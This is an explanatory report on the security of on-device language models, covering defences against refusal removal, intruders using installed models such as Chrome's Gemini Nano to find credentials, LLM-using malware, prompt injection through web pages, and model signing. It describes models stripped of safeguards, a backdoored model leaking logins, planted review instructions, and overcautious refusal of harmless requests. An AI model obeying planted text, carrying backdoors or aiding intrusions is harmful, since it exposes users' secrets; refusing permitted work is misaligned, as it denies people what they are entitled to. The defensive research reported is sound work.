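The refusal aliases had the lowest harm score of the four but ranked below the unprotected model because only about half of the answers addressed the question. Another model with aliases, when asked how to make a replica document for a prank, introduced a document and then repeated a meaningless heading. Another defence almost eliminated harmful answers on a small Llama model, but the model also refused 86 percent of harmless requests.

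INSEP had the best average score on all eight models. One of the five attacks favoured it because only INSEP's training simulates that attack, but it also clearly outperformed its competitors against the automated editing tool. However, the attackers' sample requests largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. The team did not test an attacker who optimizes a new search against the protected model, and it excluded attacks that train the model further. DDO appeared too late for the comparison.

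### False answers after tampering

*Fool's Gold* assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the model's refusals. Russinovich, of Microsoft Azure, trains the model so that removing them also makes its dangerous answers unreliable. Someone who asks the altered model for a hazardous procedure gets a fluent reply in which a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps may be wrong, with no sign of the error.

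To create this behaviour, Russinovich first collects dangerous answers from an altered copy of the model and produces a false version of each. The training program simulates the removal of refusals and trains the model to give false answers in that state. It also trains the unaltered model to keep refusing dangerous requests and answering ordinary ones. In a later stage, the program repeatedly attacks the current model, collects its answers, and trains it to prefer flawed answers to usable ones.

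An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that a model can learn such a conditional habit. After training with the simulated attack, Qwen3-14B gave the marker in 0.55 percent of replies before a real edit and in 99.98 percent afterwards. After training without the simulation, it gave the marker in 78.31 percent of replies before the edit and in 0.14 percent afterwards.

Russinovich tested the full method on chemical and biological hazards with eight models, and seven met the success criteria set in advance. In those seven, 51 to 90 percent of answers after tampering had a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written. The table gives five examples. Its last column shows how often an attacker who asked repeatedly and combined the answers could reconstruct a fully usable procedure, in a test with 24 requests per model. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

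| | Fatally flawed answers, unprotected | Fatally flawed answers, protected | Usable procedure after repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 45.2% | 72.6% | – |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 13.6% | 20.2% | – |

The defence works only if errors are common enough to make the correct answers hard to pick out. Errors were too rare on Qwen3.5-27B, so a persistent user could recover most procedures. The only model that failed the criteria was the smallest, with nine billion weights. This is discouraging for phones and browsers, which run even smaller models.

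Unlike most of the other defences, *Fool's Gold* did well against some kinds of further training. When an attacker trained Qwen3-14B to comply but didn't check whether its answers were correct, more than half of the answers remained fatally flawed, because the false answers looked just as compliant as true ones. Information from an unrelated model did more damage, reducing the share of fatally flawed answers from 83 to 30 percent. The defence also has no effect if someone tricks the unaltered model into answering, and like the aliases, it requires the vendor to keep the original weights private.

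False instructions can also be dangerous. A review found that 6.9 percent of the protected models' outputs might increase the physical hazard, compared with 1.3 percent of naturally flawed outputs from unprotected models. Someone who downloads an altered copy without knowing its history could also receive false answers stated confidently. On gpt-oss-20b, some of the damage extended to ordinary questions about laboratory procedures. Russinovich considers disclosure and a record of each model's origin necessary for deployment, and does not claim to have shown that the false answers are consistently safe.

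Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection would require removing the dangerous knowledge itself. Vendors could leave such material out of the training data, but that doesn't help with models that already exist. Russinovich notes that methods for removing knowledge from a finished model have a poor record, because attackers can often recover the supposedly removed knowledge. Removal also affects legitimate users, such as a chemist who needs to know which substances must never come into contact.

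### Side effects in altered models

Removing refusals often does little measurable damage to a model's other abilities. In the tests by Kuo and colleagues, it lowered the unprotected Llama model's general knowledge score from 68.0 to 67.0 percent and slightly improved how well the model followed ordinary instructions. But such averages can miss changes that matter to users. Young cites research in which altered models made more optimistic decisions in a task they had never refused.

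Altered models may also be less useful than their makers believe. Editing tools often count refusals by searching for typical phrases, such as an apology at the start. A model can avoid those phrases and still not answer, or answer with nonsense. In an informal comparison Young mentions, phrase matching found three to five refusals per 100 requests, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33. Young's experiments did not confirm such a large undercount on average, but the two methods differed by about seven percentage points per model.

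People who download an altered copy must also trust whoever made it. In *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Markovic (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open-weight model. When a programming assistant used the model and the trigger appeared, the model revealed a project's login credentials. A copy advertised as having no refusals would be a good way to spread such a backdoor, because users expect it to differ from the vendor's original and may have no trusted version to compare it with.

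### How much harm removal adds

One argument for limited concern is that much of what small models know comes from public text, which a determined person can also find with a search engine. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, discussed this early on in *Public Safety*, which describes how language models can reproduce existing, non-sensitive information that could help with a weapon. It also warned that people could train open-weight models further on specialized data.

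Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it capable of carrying out harmful requests. Young cites a test in which an edit raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study, altered models did not refuse to insert security flaws into software, but the small ones often failed at the task. Even Qwen3-14B, which is several times larger than the models in browsers, gave fully usable answers to dangerous requests only 15.4 percent of the time in Russinovich's tests of the unprotected model after its refusals were removed.

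Refusals also hinder legitimate work. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, the original Gemma-2-9B refused about one in five harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. Security staff may need a model to read malicious code, and Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight model, to investigate a break-in to its own systems, according to AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?*. Safety researchers remove refusals to find out what a model could do if misused. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open weights with greater transparency, wider testing and less market concentration.

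Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI carried out such a test by training the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that the release would not be "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Hundreds of altered versions appeared after the release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that if every company compares its model with the latest competitor, each release can seem to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

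The argument that local models are too incompetent to be dangerous weakens as they become more capable. After losing its refusals, the unprotected Gemma 4 31B made a fatal error in only 1.8 percent of its answers about chemical and biological hazards. A phone can't run it, but a powerful PC can, and vendors keep fitting more ability into fewer weights. Mistakes are also hard to reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. An automatic update may replace the model file in a browser's folder, but not a copy that someone saved elsewhere.

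The harm therefore depends on the request. Making a chemical weapon takes scarce expertise, materials and laboratory skill, and a small model without refusals supplies little of these. Fraud and harassment mostly take a willingness to write the messages and the ability to produce many of them. A model that makes serious mistakes in chemistry may still write a thousand convincing scam messages, each addressed to a different person, at almost no cost and with no vendor who could notice. Fraud and harassment are the more immediate concern for on-device models.

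Companies that use local models have begun to receive advice on these risks. On October 16, 2026, Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, a white paper by Microsoft and Nvidia. It sorts the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types. According to Markovic, the paper states that a system's risk depends largely on its use and the safeguards around it, not on openness alone. Once an organization holds the weights, however, the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", and the organization may have to supply its own.

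The white paper also warns that training a model further, merging it with another or compressing it can unintentionally weaken its refusals without changing its performance on ordinary tasks. A company that has tested only the full-size original therefore doesn't know how the compressed version on its employees' laptops will respond to a dangerous request.

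## How intruders can use a model that is already installed

An intruder on a PC can use its language model without changing any weights. Security specialists call this living off the land, which means using legitimate programs already on the machine and bringing in little or no malware. For example, intruders use PowerShell, which comes with Windows and helps administrators automate their work, to search for files or start other programs. Antivirus software has no malicious file to recognize, and the intruder's commands look much like an administrator's. Checking the model's signature doesn't help either, because the file is the vendor's original.

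The approach is common. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that six in ten of its detections in 2023 pointed to such methods rather than traditional malware. In 2022 the Russian group Sandworm used this approach against the control systems of a Ukrainian substation, tripping its circuit breakers and causing a power cut.

### What a language model adds to the tools on a PC

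Ordinary tools follow literal instructions. PowerShell can list every file that contains the word "password", but it can't distinguish a company's password rules from a list of working logins. So intruders have had to read the files themselves, or copy them in bulk and sort them later. A language model can do much of this reading on the device.

A model on the victim's own PC needs no account, and nobody outside the machine sees the prompts. If malware sends the files to a cloud model instead, the provider can close the account, and the victim's employer can block traffic to the provider's servers. Using the local model also leaves the intruder with less data to send out. Copying a 20-gigabyte folder out of a company may set off an alarm, whereas a private key takes up a few kilobytes. The break-in still causes some network traffic, because the intruder has to get in and send the result out.

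Oesch and colleagues demonstrated the idea with Gemma 3, a small open-weight model, on a computer whose user had installed it through Ollama, a popular program for running local models. Their script contained only descriptions of what its parts should do, so a scanner that examined it would have found no malicious code. Gemma wrote the missing code on the victim's machine, and the finished program secretly deleted files from a collection of training data.

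An intruder who relies on this method can use only the model the victim already has, and that model may refuse some requests. Gemma refused an openly malicious request but readily wrote a program that lists all the files in a folder. Oesch and colleagues therefore advise organizations to regard refusals as a security feature, and to treat a copy without refusals on a work computer as a risk. This protection is limited, however, because sorting documents is normal office work that a model has little reason to refuse, even when an intruder requests it.

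### Gemini Nano's scores on an intruder's tasks

Few people install Ollama, but many have a model that came with their browser. William Fleshman of the Army Cyber Institute and Joseph Lucas of Nvidia published a study of Chrome's Gemini Nano in November 2026. They assume the intruder already has an ordinary user's access, for instance after a phishing attack, but no administrator rights. The table shows how well the model did on tasks such an intruder might give it.

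| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| **Find files with credentials among convincing decoys** | F1 0.77 |
| **Find files with credentials among ordinary program files** | F1 0.91 |
| **Name the type of credential** | F1 0.68 |
| **Find emails with any personal data** | F1 0.92 |
| **Find emails with contact, financial or government ID data** | F1 0.74 |
| **Name the type of personal data** | F1 0.68 |
| **Say what a photo shows, with ten possible answers** | 98% correct |
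| **Call the right tool with the right details, or none if none fits** | 86% correct |

Credentials are secrets that give access to something, such as passwords and private keys. The F1 score combines recall, the share of the wanted files that the model finds, with precision, the share of flagged files that are really wanted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the test with decoys, half of the 500 files contained credentials and the other half contained only lookalikes, such as placeholder passwords. Recall was 0.93 and precision was 0.65, so the model found about 232 of the 250 files with credentials but also flagged about 125 of the 250 decoys. When ordinary program files replaced the decoys, recall stayed the same and precision rose to 0.90.

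Fleshman and Lucas consider the second test closer to a real computer, where decoys are rare, but credentials are also rare on a real computer. If half of the files in that test again contained credentials, a precision of 0.90 means that the model wrongly flagged about one ordinary file in ten. At that rate, on a PC with 10,000 files, 20 of them with credentials, it would find about 19 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. The intruder would still have to examine about a tenth of the files, which saves a lot of work but much less than one might expect from a score of 0.91.

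Searching 10,000 short files would also take the test laptop about four hours on its graphics chip, at about 1.4 seconds per prompt, or ten hours on its main processor, at 3.7 seconds. The model can process only 9,216 words and word fragments at once, so an intruder would have to split longer documents. The study does not compare the model with a simple search for typical patterns, which would be far faster and would find many of the same keys and passwords.

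The email scores should be read with caution because they measure how often Gemini Nano agreed with another AI model, built to detect personal data, whose answers were treated as correct. On tool use, 90 to 92 percent of Gemini Nano's calls were correct when one of the available tools suited the request. When none did, it should have done nothing, but in a quarter of these cases it invented a plausible-looking call. Each unnecessary action wastes an intruder's time and may leave a trace.

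### Planning and execution in a simulated break-in

Fleshman and Lucas then combined these tasks into a single operation. The target PC held an encrypted archive of five files, one containing a private key for logging in to other computers. The researchers supplied an artificial webcam picture that showed the archive's password on a sticky note on the desk. The model had 20 steps to read the password, open the archive, find the file with the key and copy it to a collection folder.

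When given the open goal of recovering any credentials, the model succeeded in 60 percent of trials. It carried out individual actions reliably but often failed to identify credentials it had found, and used up its steps on needless actions. When given a numbered plan and a checklist of completed steps, it succeeded in 82 percent of trials (41 of 50). In two of the nine failures, it did everything right until the end, when it copied a to-do list instead of the key. In the other seven, it initially misread the password and ran out of steps after correcting the mistake. Most of these seven might have succeeded with more steps.

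Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model is an unreliable planner but can reliably carry out someone else's plan. It is plausible that a plan helps, because a checklist spares a small model from keeping track of its own progress, which this model did badly. But the second version also named the exact key to look for, so the plan alone may not explain all of the gain from 60 to 82 percent.

Whoever wrote that plan also had to know about the sticky note and the archive, which a real intruder would have to discover first. A local model therefore seems most useful for a routine that works on almost any PC, such as going through the documents folder and setting aside files with logins. An intruder can write that routine once and use it on many victims.

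### Confirmed criminal use

Criminals already use language models for this kind of sorting, but the models mostly run on other people's servers. *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims* (Sims, 2026) describes Volta-Autodoxer, malware that collates and evaluates stolen data ranging from passwords to food delivery receipts. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes malware that uses a cloud model to rank a victim's assets by value. That malware can switch to another model if the first refuses, or skip the AI step entirely, so its makers evidently consider the model useful but not essential.

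*How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) sorts five families of malware that use AI by where they get their model. Only the ransomware PromptLock ran its model on the infected computer. Researchers at New York University built it, and the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*. The table compares PromptLock with other reported cases.

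| Case | Where the model runs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **QuietVault** | Behind AI tools that the victim has installed | Used in real attacks |
| **LameHug** | On Hugging Face's servers | Used in real attacks |
| **Resale of access to exposed Ollama servers** | On other people's computers, over the internet | Criminal business |
| **PromptLock** | On the infected computer | University prototype |
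| **ClosedQuorum** | On the servers of up to four AI companies | Real-world use not confirmed |

QuietVault comes closest to the scenario in the Chrome study. It steals software developers' access tokens, then uses AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists it as observed in operations, which confirms that criminals have misused installed AI tools. These tools may not have run a local model, because such tools often send their prompts to a cloud service. Fishbein does not name the provider behind them.

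The resale business does involve self-hosted models. Fishbein cites a survey that counted more than 175,000 computers whose owners had left Ollama open to the internet, and a criminal operation that sells subscriptions to a service running on such machines. But the buyers want computing power, not help searching the owner's files.

An attacker who used a local model would not depend on access to a commercial service. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes ClosedQuorum, malware that does depend on it. The malware is designed to steal logins and cryptocurrency, and it has up to four commercial models vote on its next action. It needs working access keys for these services, and the version in public circulation contained only placeholders. If an attacker supplied real keys, the providers could still cancel them.

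None of these reports documents a criminal using a model built into a browser or an operating system, but that is weak evidence that it never happens. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* calls experts' knowledge of how attackers use language models "severely limited", and notes that most of it comes from the companies that provide the models. A provider can't observe prompts to a model on a victim's PC, so its reports would miss this kind of misuse. However, criminals who can easily get access to a stronger cloud model have little reason to use a weaker local one. Such use is probably still rare, though nobody has a good way to count it.

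### Misuse by websites and extensions

According to TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, any website with an encrypted connection, which nearly all sites now have, can run Chrome's installed model without breaking into anything. Chrome doesn't ask for consent, show that the model is in use or limit how often a site calls it.

A site that does this gets answers only to text it supplied and can't use the model to read the visitor's files, so it is much less dangerous than an intruder. It can still use the visitor's electricity and computing time. At the 1.4 seconds per prompt that Fleshman and Lucas measured, a page that stays open for five minutes could process about 210 prompts, and 10,000 visitors would process about two million. The site's owner could use the visitors' models to write spam for free. Fleshman and Lucas also cite research showing that a site can tell what class of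 hardware a visitor has from whether the model is available and how fast it runs, which helps advertisers and others recognize the device later.

Attackers can also target the model itself. Mint Security warns that text planted in a web page can steer the model when a site or an extension processes that page. For example, if a shopping site uses the model to summarize reviews, a seller could post a review with a hidden instruction to praise the product. A misleading summary is a nuisance, but the attack could do more damage if an extension acts on the model's answer.

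Browser extensions, small programs that people add to their browser, are the more serious risk because many can read every page the user opens, including webmail. A malicious extension could use the local model to pick out the few messages worth stealing. Malicious extensions are well documented. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) describes 18 for Chrome and one for Edge that stole cryptocurrency and logins. The evidence for misuse of the local model, however, consists of demonstrations rather than real thefts. One was a talk at the RSA security conference in March 2026 that Fleshman and Lucas mention.

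This attack is easy to confuse with a better-known one on browser assistants whose models run on company servers. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security showed how a single extension could take over AI features in five products. In Chrome, the extension could read local files and switch on the camera and microphone until Google fixed the flaw in January 2026. The attack exploited the broad powers that browsers give an assistant, so removing Gemini Nano would not have prevented it.

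### Why Chrome excludes intruders from its threat model

A threat model states which attackers a product should withstand. Google's threat model for Chrome includes malicious websites, but not people who already run software under the user's account. According to the *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, no protection inside Chrome could hold against such people, because they can replace its program files, change its settings and read all the user's data. The same reasoning applies to extensions that malware on the PC installs. Microsoft's Edge team also excludes local attacks, and the company's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* presents the underlying ideas as valid for all modern browsers.

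Google applied this policy to a report from Fleshman and Lucas. Chrome is supposed to start the first download of the model only after a person has clicked or typed something. The two found ways around this check, and Google marked their report "Won't Fix".

They accept that an intruder with the user's rights can do whatever the user can, but they object that some tasks, such as reading thousands of documents, still take the intruder a lot of effort, and much less with the model. They also expect the problem to grow, because Google has every reason to make Gemini Nano better at reading and summarizing, and intruders benefit from each improvement without any extra work. The exclusion may even make Chrome more attractive to attackers, who can expect Google to leave such weaknesses unfixed.

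Chromium is right that Chrome can't reliably keep the model from someone who controls the account, and a stricter check before the download would only delay such a person. But a product can make an attack easier without having a flaw that its maker can fix. The practical disagreement is about how much easier the installed model makes an attack. An intruder could download a small model, but a download of several gigabytes from an unfamiliar source is more conspicuous than a file that Chrome put there months ago. LameHug's makers did without a local model by using a remote service. A local model therefore mainly helps an intruder avoid notice, which matters most in organizations that watch their network closely.

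### Switching the model off

Browser makers leave this problem to others, so whoever administers the computer has to protect it. Companies control Chrome through enterprise policies, which are settings that an administrator imposes on all the organization's computers. Fleshman and Lucas tested several of these policies.

| Policy | Does it stop misuse of the model? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled, set to false** | Yes, in new browser profiles too | Web applications that use the built-in AI stop working |
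| **GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings, set to 1** | Yes, because Chrome deletes the model and doesn't download it again | All features that need the local model disappear |
| **Restrictions on developer tools** | Only in part, because other ways to reach the model remain | Developers lose tools for testing and automation |

None of these restrictions is on by default. A US military configuration guide for Chrome on Windows, which STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces, requires the setting that blocks the download. Edge has the same policy, which takes effect without a restart, according to Windows Report's *You Can Now Block Automatic AI Model Downloads in Edge and Chrome*. Private users can turn the model off in Chrome's settings if the switch is available.

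A less obvious drawback of removing the model is weaker protection against fraud. Google explains that Chrome has used the local model since version 137 to help recognize tech support scams, in which a fake warning frightens people into giving a stranger remote access to their computer. Removing the model takes a tool away from intruders but may make it slightly easier for them to get in. *Google enlists AI to sniff out fake antivirus warnings and phishing traps* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that Google is adding scam detection that runs on its servers, so people who turn on Chrome's Enhanced Protection may lose less. They would then rely on a server, which the local model was meant to avoid.

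A policy is also not a strict security barrier, and Chromium generally doesn't count it as a security bug if a local user gets around one, except on ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops. An intruder without administrator rights normally can't change a policy that applies to the whole machine, but might find another browser or model on it. Switching off Gemini Nano still makes sense where nobody uses it, because this disrupts little and removes the intruder's easiest option. Fleshman and Lucas recommend this, and advise everyone else to treat the model like PowerShell, as a useful tool that needs monitoring.

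### Signs that endpoint monitoring can see

Many companies run monitoring software on their endpoints, the laptops and other devices that employees use directly. It records which programs start, what started them and which files they touch. It can't see what a model is working out, and the model's calculations cause no network traffic. Fleshman and Lucas suggest looking for side effects:

- A script starts Chrome, when normally the user does so by clicking an icon. The browser uses a separate profile and often has no visible window.
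- The script that started Chrome waits for connections from the same computer, and the browser connects to it shortly afterwards.
- Model files appear in a browser profile that never downloaded them.

They observed these signs in their own experiments and have not tested them on logs from computers in everyday use, so the rate of false alarms is unknown and probably varies a great deal. Software developers routinely test websites with a browser that a script starts in a fresh profile, and Hanff's audit of websites worked in much the same way. On an accountant's laptop, the same event would be unusual enough to investigate.

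An intruder's other actions may be easier to detect than the use of the model. Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, flagged one version of the researchers' software because it could take screenshots and move the mouse, as a known set of intrusion tools can. It did not flag a simpler version. If an intruder only has the model read documents, monitoring software records file reads and a running browser, both normal on an office PC. Reading thousands of files in a short time could still stand out.

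Organizations that run their own models can record more. Oesch and colleagues propose logging every prompt and reply with the user and the time, and raising an alarm at unusual requests, such as a burst of requests for code from someone who never writes any. This requires a runtime that keeps such records. The logs would also be worth stealing, because they would contain any private text people gave the model. Oesch and colleagues also propose letting users turn off code generation if they don't need it.

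### What browser makers could add

Fleshman and Lucas propose changes that browser makers could adopt without promising to stop intruders. The browser could report to the company's administrators which sites use the model and how often, which would reveal less than a log of prompts. It could show the user when the model is running, as it does for the camera and microphone. It could also tie each downloaded model to one browser profile so that a copy would not work in another.

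A preview version of Opera already goes further in one respect, letting websites and extensions use local models only with permission for each site (Vargas, 2026, *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop*). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, opposes giving web pages access to a browser's model through Google's interface, according to TWiT.

Permissions and indicators would help mainly against websites, which can't approve their own requests. They would do little against an intruder, who can grant the permission in the user's name and run the browser without a visible window. Reports to administrators are more promising if the browser promptly sends them to another machine. An intruder could switch off the reporting, but the sudden stop would give administrators a reason to investigate the laptop.

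## Checking model files and testing model behaviour

Comparing a model's files with the ones the vendor published shows whether anyone has altered them. A device rarely has a second copy of a four-gigabyte file, so software compares hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Without a trusted file or hash, testers have to judge the model by its answers, which is a much less reliable way to detect deliberate tampering.

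### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, which programs usually display as 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit. Two files can share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows how to alter a file and keep its SHA-256 hash.

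The expected hash has to come from a place the attacker can't change. If a website lists the hash next to the download, someone who breaks into the site can replace both. A digital signature, which is a value made with a secret key, avoids this problem. Anyone can use the signature to check who vouched for a file and whether the file has been altered.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how this works. Suppose the publisher's public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33, the secret key is 7, and the model's hash is 5. The publisher raises the hash to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

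5^7 = 78,125 = 2,367 × 33 + 14

The signature is 14, and the publisher sends it out with the model. The device knows only the public key. It raises the signature to the power of 3 and divides by 33:

14^3 = 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5

The remainder is 5, which matches the hash that the device computes from the file. If someone altered the model and its hash became 6, the two numbers would differ, and the attacker would need the secret key to make a new signature. Anyone could guess a key as small as 7, but real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits.

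The device must also verify whose public key it is using. Browsers and operating systems often have their vendor's key built in. For other publishers, the device can use a certificate, which is a statement linking a key to a name, signed by an organization the device already trusts.

### One altered label list

Suppose the vendor of the skin app adds a small language model that explains each result. The app now depends on six files. The vendor puts the hash of each file in a list called a manifest and signs it, so that one signature covers all six files. An intruder then swaps "melanoma" and "harmless" in the label list on a patient's phone. The table shows what a check finds. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

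| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash computed on the phone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | 7c41 | 7c41 | Match |
| **Computation graph** | e09b | e09b | Match |
| **Label list** | 52d8 | b61f | Mismatch |
| **Tokenizer** | 0fa3 | 0fa3 | Match |
| **Chat template** | 96ce | 96ce | Match |
| **Adapter** | d517 | d517 | Match |

The signature on the manifest is still valid, because the intruder changed only the label list. But the list's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the whole check fails and the app should refuse to run the model. The result shows which file changed but not how, since correcting a spelling mistake in the list would cause the same mismatch.

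The intruder could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the manifest would no longer match its signature. If the intruder signed the new manifest with another key, the signature would be valid but under the wrong name, so the attack would work only if the app doesn't check the name.

A manifest protects only the files it lists. If the vendor had signed just the weights and the graph, the swapped labels would have passed the check. The check should also reject extra files, because a runtime might load an added template instead of the original one.

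Signing all the files together also stops an attacker from combining genuine files that don't belong together, such as new weights and an old adapter. According to Google, every new version of Chrome's main model needs a new set of adapters. A vendor that updates adapters separately can sign each one together with the hash of the weights it was made for.

### A common format for signed models

Software companies have signed their programs for decades, but people have usually shared models without signatures. RAND lists weak provenance controls, such as having no way to verify a model's lineage, among the reasons models have become easier to manipulate. Google (2025) points out that nobody can inspect a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, so users need another basis for trusting them.

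In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free program that signs and verifies models in any format. Staff from Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later use, including when someone uploads the model to a public collection or builds it into an app.

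In June 2025, the group made its file format a common standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which works like the skin app's manifest. The format lists the hash of every file, and one signature covers the whole list. The list and signature are in a separate file, so publishers don't have to change the model itself.

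Publishers can sign a model with a key they already have or use Sigstore, a free service, so they don't have to guard a secret key for years. The publisher logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key. Sigstore also records each signature in a transparency log, a public list that anyone can add to but nobody can secretly remove entries from. The log doesn't stop a thief from signing a model in a company's name, but the company can find the entry if it checks the log.

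Google tested model signing on Kaggle, its website for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload models as usual and the site automatically signs them in their names. The site also checks the signature and displays the result. This is convenient, but a signature added at upload can't reveal tampering between training and upload. Users who rely on the displayed result also have to trust the site, although they can download the signature and check it themselves.

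NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It also uses the signing format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, as NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains. IBM signs its Granite models, but IBM's *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, wants to extend signing to the records that accompany a model. CoSAI's board approved its paper on this, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), in September 2025.

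A published signature is useful only if someone checks it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares the hashes of downloaded files, but users must check the signature themselves. They have to find the exact version of the model, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run another program. *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) warns that hard-to-use tools can lead people to configure the check wrongly or skip it.

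These projects mainly serve developers and companies that download models. People who use phone apps never see an OMS signature and depend on the app or the operating system to check the files.

### Checks by Google, Apple and Microsoft

Chrome receives many of its parts through a system named Component Updater. According to Chromium's *Component Updater* document, every component arrives as a signed archive. Chrome's code contains the hash of each component's public key, so Chrome won't accept a package as Google's if someone else signed it, even if the signature is valid. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* considers a model as safe as Chrome's other code if this system has verified its origin.

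That verification happens on delivery. When the browser starts later, the installer code from Chromium (2014) finds the installed version, reads its description file and runs the component's own check. The shared code doesn't repeat the signature check, so protection at this point depends on the component. A check that only confirmed that the weights file exists would accept altered weights. Hanff found that Gemini Nano's weights are stored with data for checking file contents. Chrome could use this data for a fuller check, but its presence doesn't show when Chrome does so.

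Apple protects its own system files more continuously. *Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) describes the signed system volume, the read-only part of the disk that holds macOS. The volume uses a tree of hashes, in which each small block of data has a hash, groups of these hashes have a hash of their own, and so on up to a single value. This lets the Mac check each block as it reads it, without first reading the whole disk.

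A hash tree would also suit large models. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a four-gigabyte model takes four seconds, a noticeable delay if it happens every time an app starts. With a tree, the device can check each block as it loads and stop at the first altered one.

Apple delivers many components of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, as cryptexes on Macs with Apple's own chips, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025). A cryptex is a cryptographically sealed disk image that the system attaches as a unit. An intruder with an ordinary user's rights would find it much harder to alter a file in a cryptex than in a browser profile.

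Microsoft delivers Phi Silica through Windows Update, which installs only packages with a valid Microsoft signature. As with Chrome, a check at delivery doesn't guarantee that the model is still unaltered when an app loads it months later. Flores and colleagues recommend that developers who add models to their own Windows apps verify them with a Sigstore signature or a hash, and separately check files such as label lists before the app uses them.

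### How a file check can miss an altered model

The most common gap in checking model files is timing. If the device checks a model only during installation, an intruder can edit it afterwards. Checking it each time the app starts is better, but only if the app uses exactly the data it checked. If the app hashes the file and then opens it again, an attacker can swap the file in between. The app should read the file into memory once, then check and use that copy. Even then, an attacker who can write to memory may change the weights later.

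Compressing a model changes its hash, so the signature on the full-size model can't verify the compressed copy. A volunteer who compresses a model may add their own signature, but this shows only that the file came from the volunteer. The original publisher can solve the problem by signing every compressed version. Otherwise, a user can compress the signed original with the same program and settings and compare the hashes, if the program always produces identical files from the same input. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor that the publisher designed to appear after compression.

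An attacker can also restore an old version that the vendor signed, and every hash and signature would be valid. The old SafetyCore detector, for example, would again misclassify adversarial examples that no longer work on its successor. To prevent this, the device has to store the lowest version number it may accept where the attacker can't lower it. Chrome deletes other versions of a component when it starts, which leaves fewer old copies on the disk, but an intruder with the user's rights can supply one. OMS allows for details such as the model version, but its basic check establishes only that a model is genuine, not that it is the latest.

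A publisher can sign a bad model, too. An employee may have added a backdoor during training, or the company may have started from a model that someone else had tampered with. A hobbyist can sign a language model that doesn't refuse requests, and checking the signature will only confirm that the model comes from the hobbyist.

Google (2023) uses the example of PoisonGPT to explain the value and limits of signing a model. In this demonstration, a security company altered a language model to state a false fact and uploaded it under a name almost identical to the original publisher's. With signatures, such a copy would either fail the check or be traceable to whoever uploaded it. But Google adds that people can't answer every question about a model from its signature. It recommends combining signatures with SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built. Such a record can show which data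 and earlier models were used to build a model, so investigators know where to look once they suspect a fault.

The program that checks a model can itself be fake or altered. NVIDIA advises users to check the program's hash before installing it, because attackers publish malicious programs under similar names. On a device that an attacker controls, even a genuine checking program may not be enough, because the attacker can edit it to always report success.

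### MMGuard

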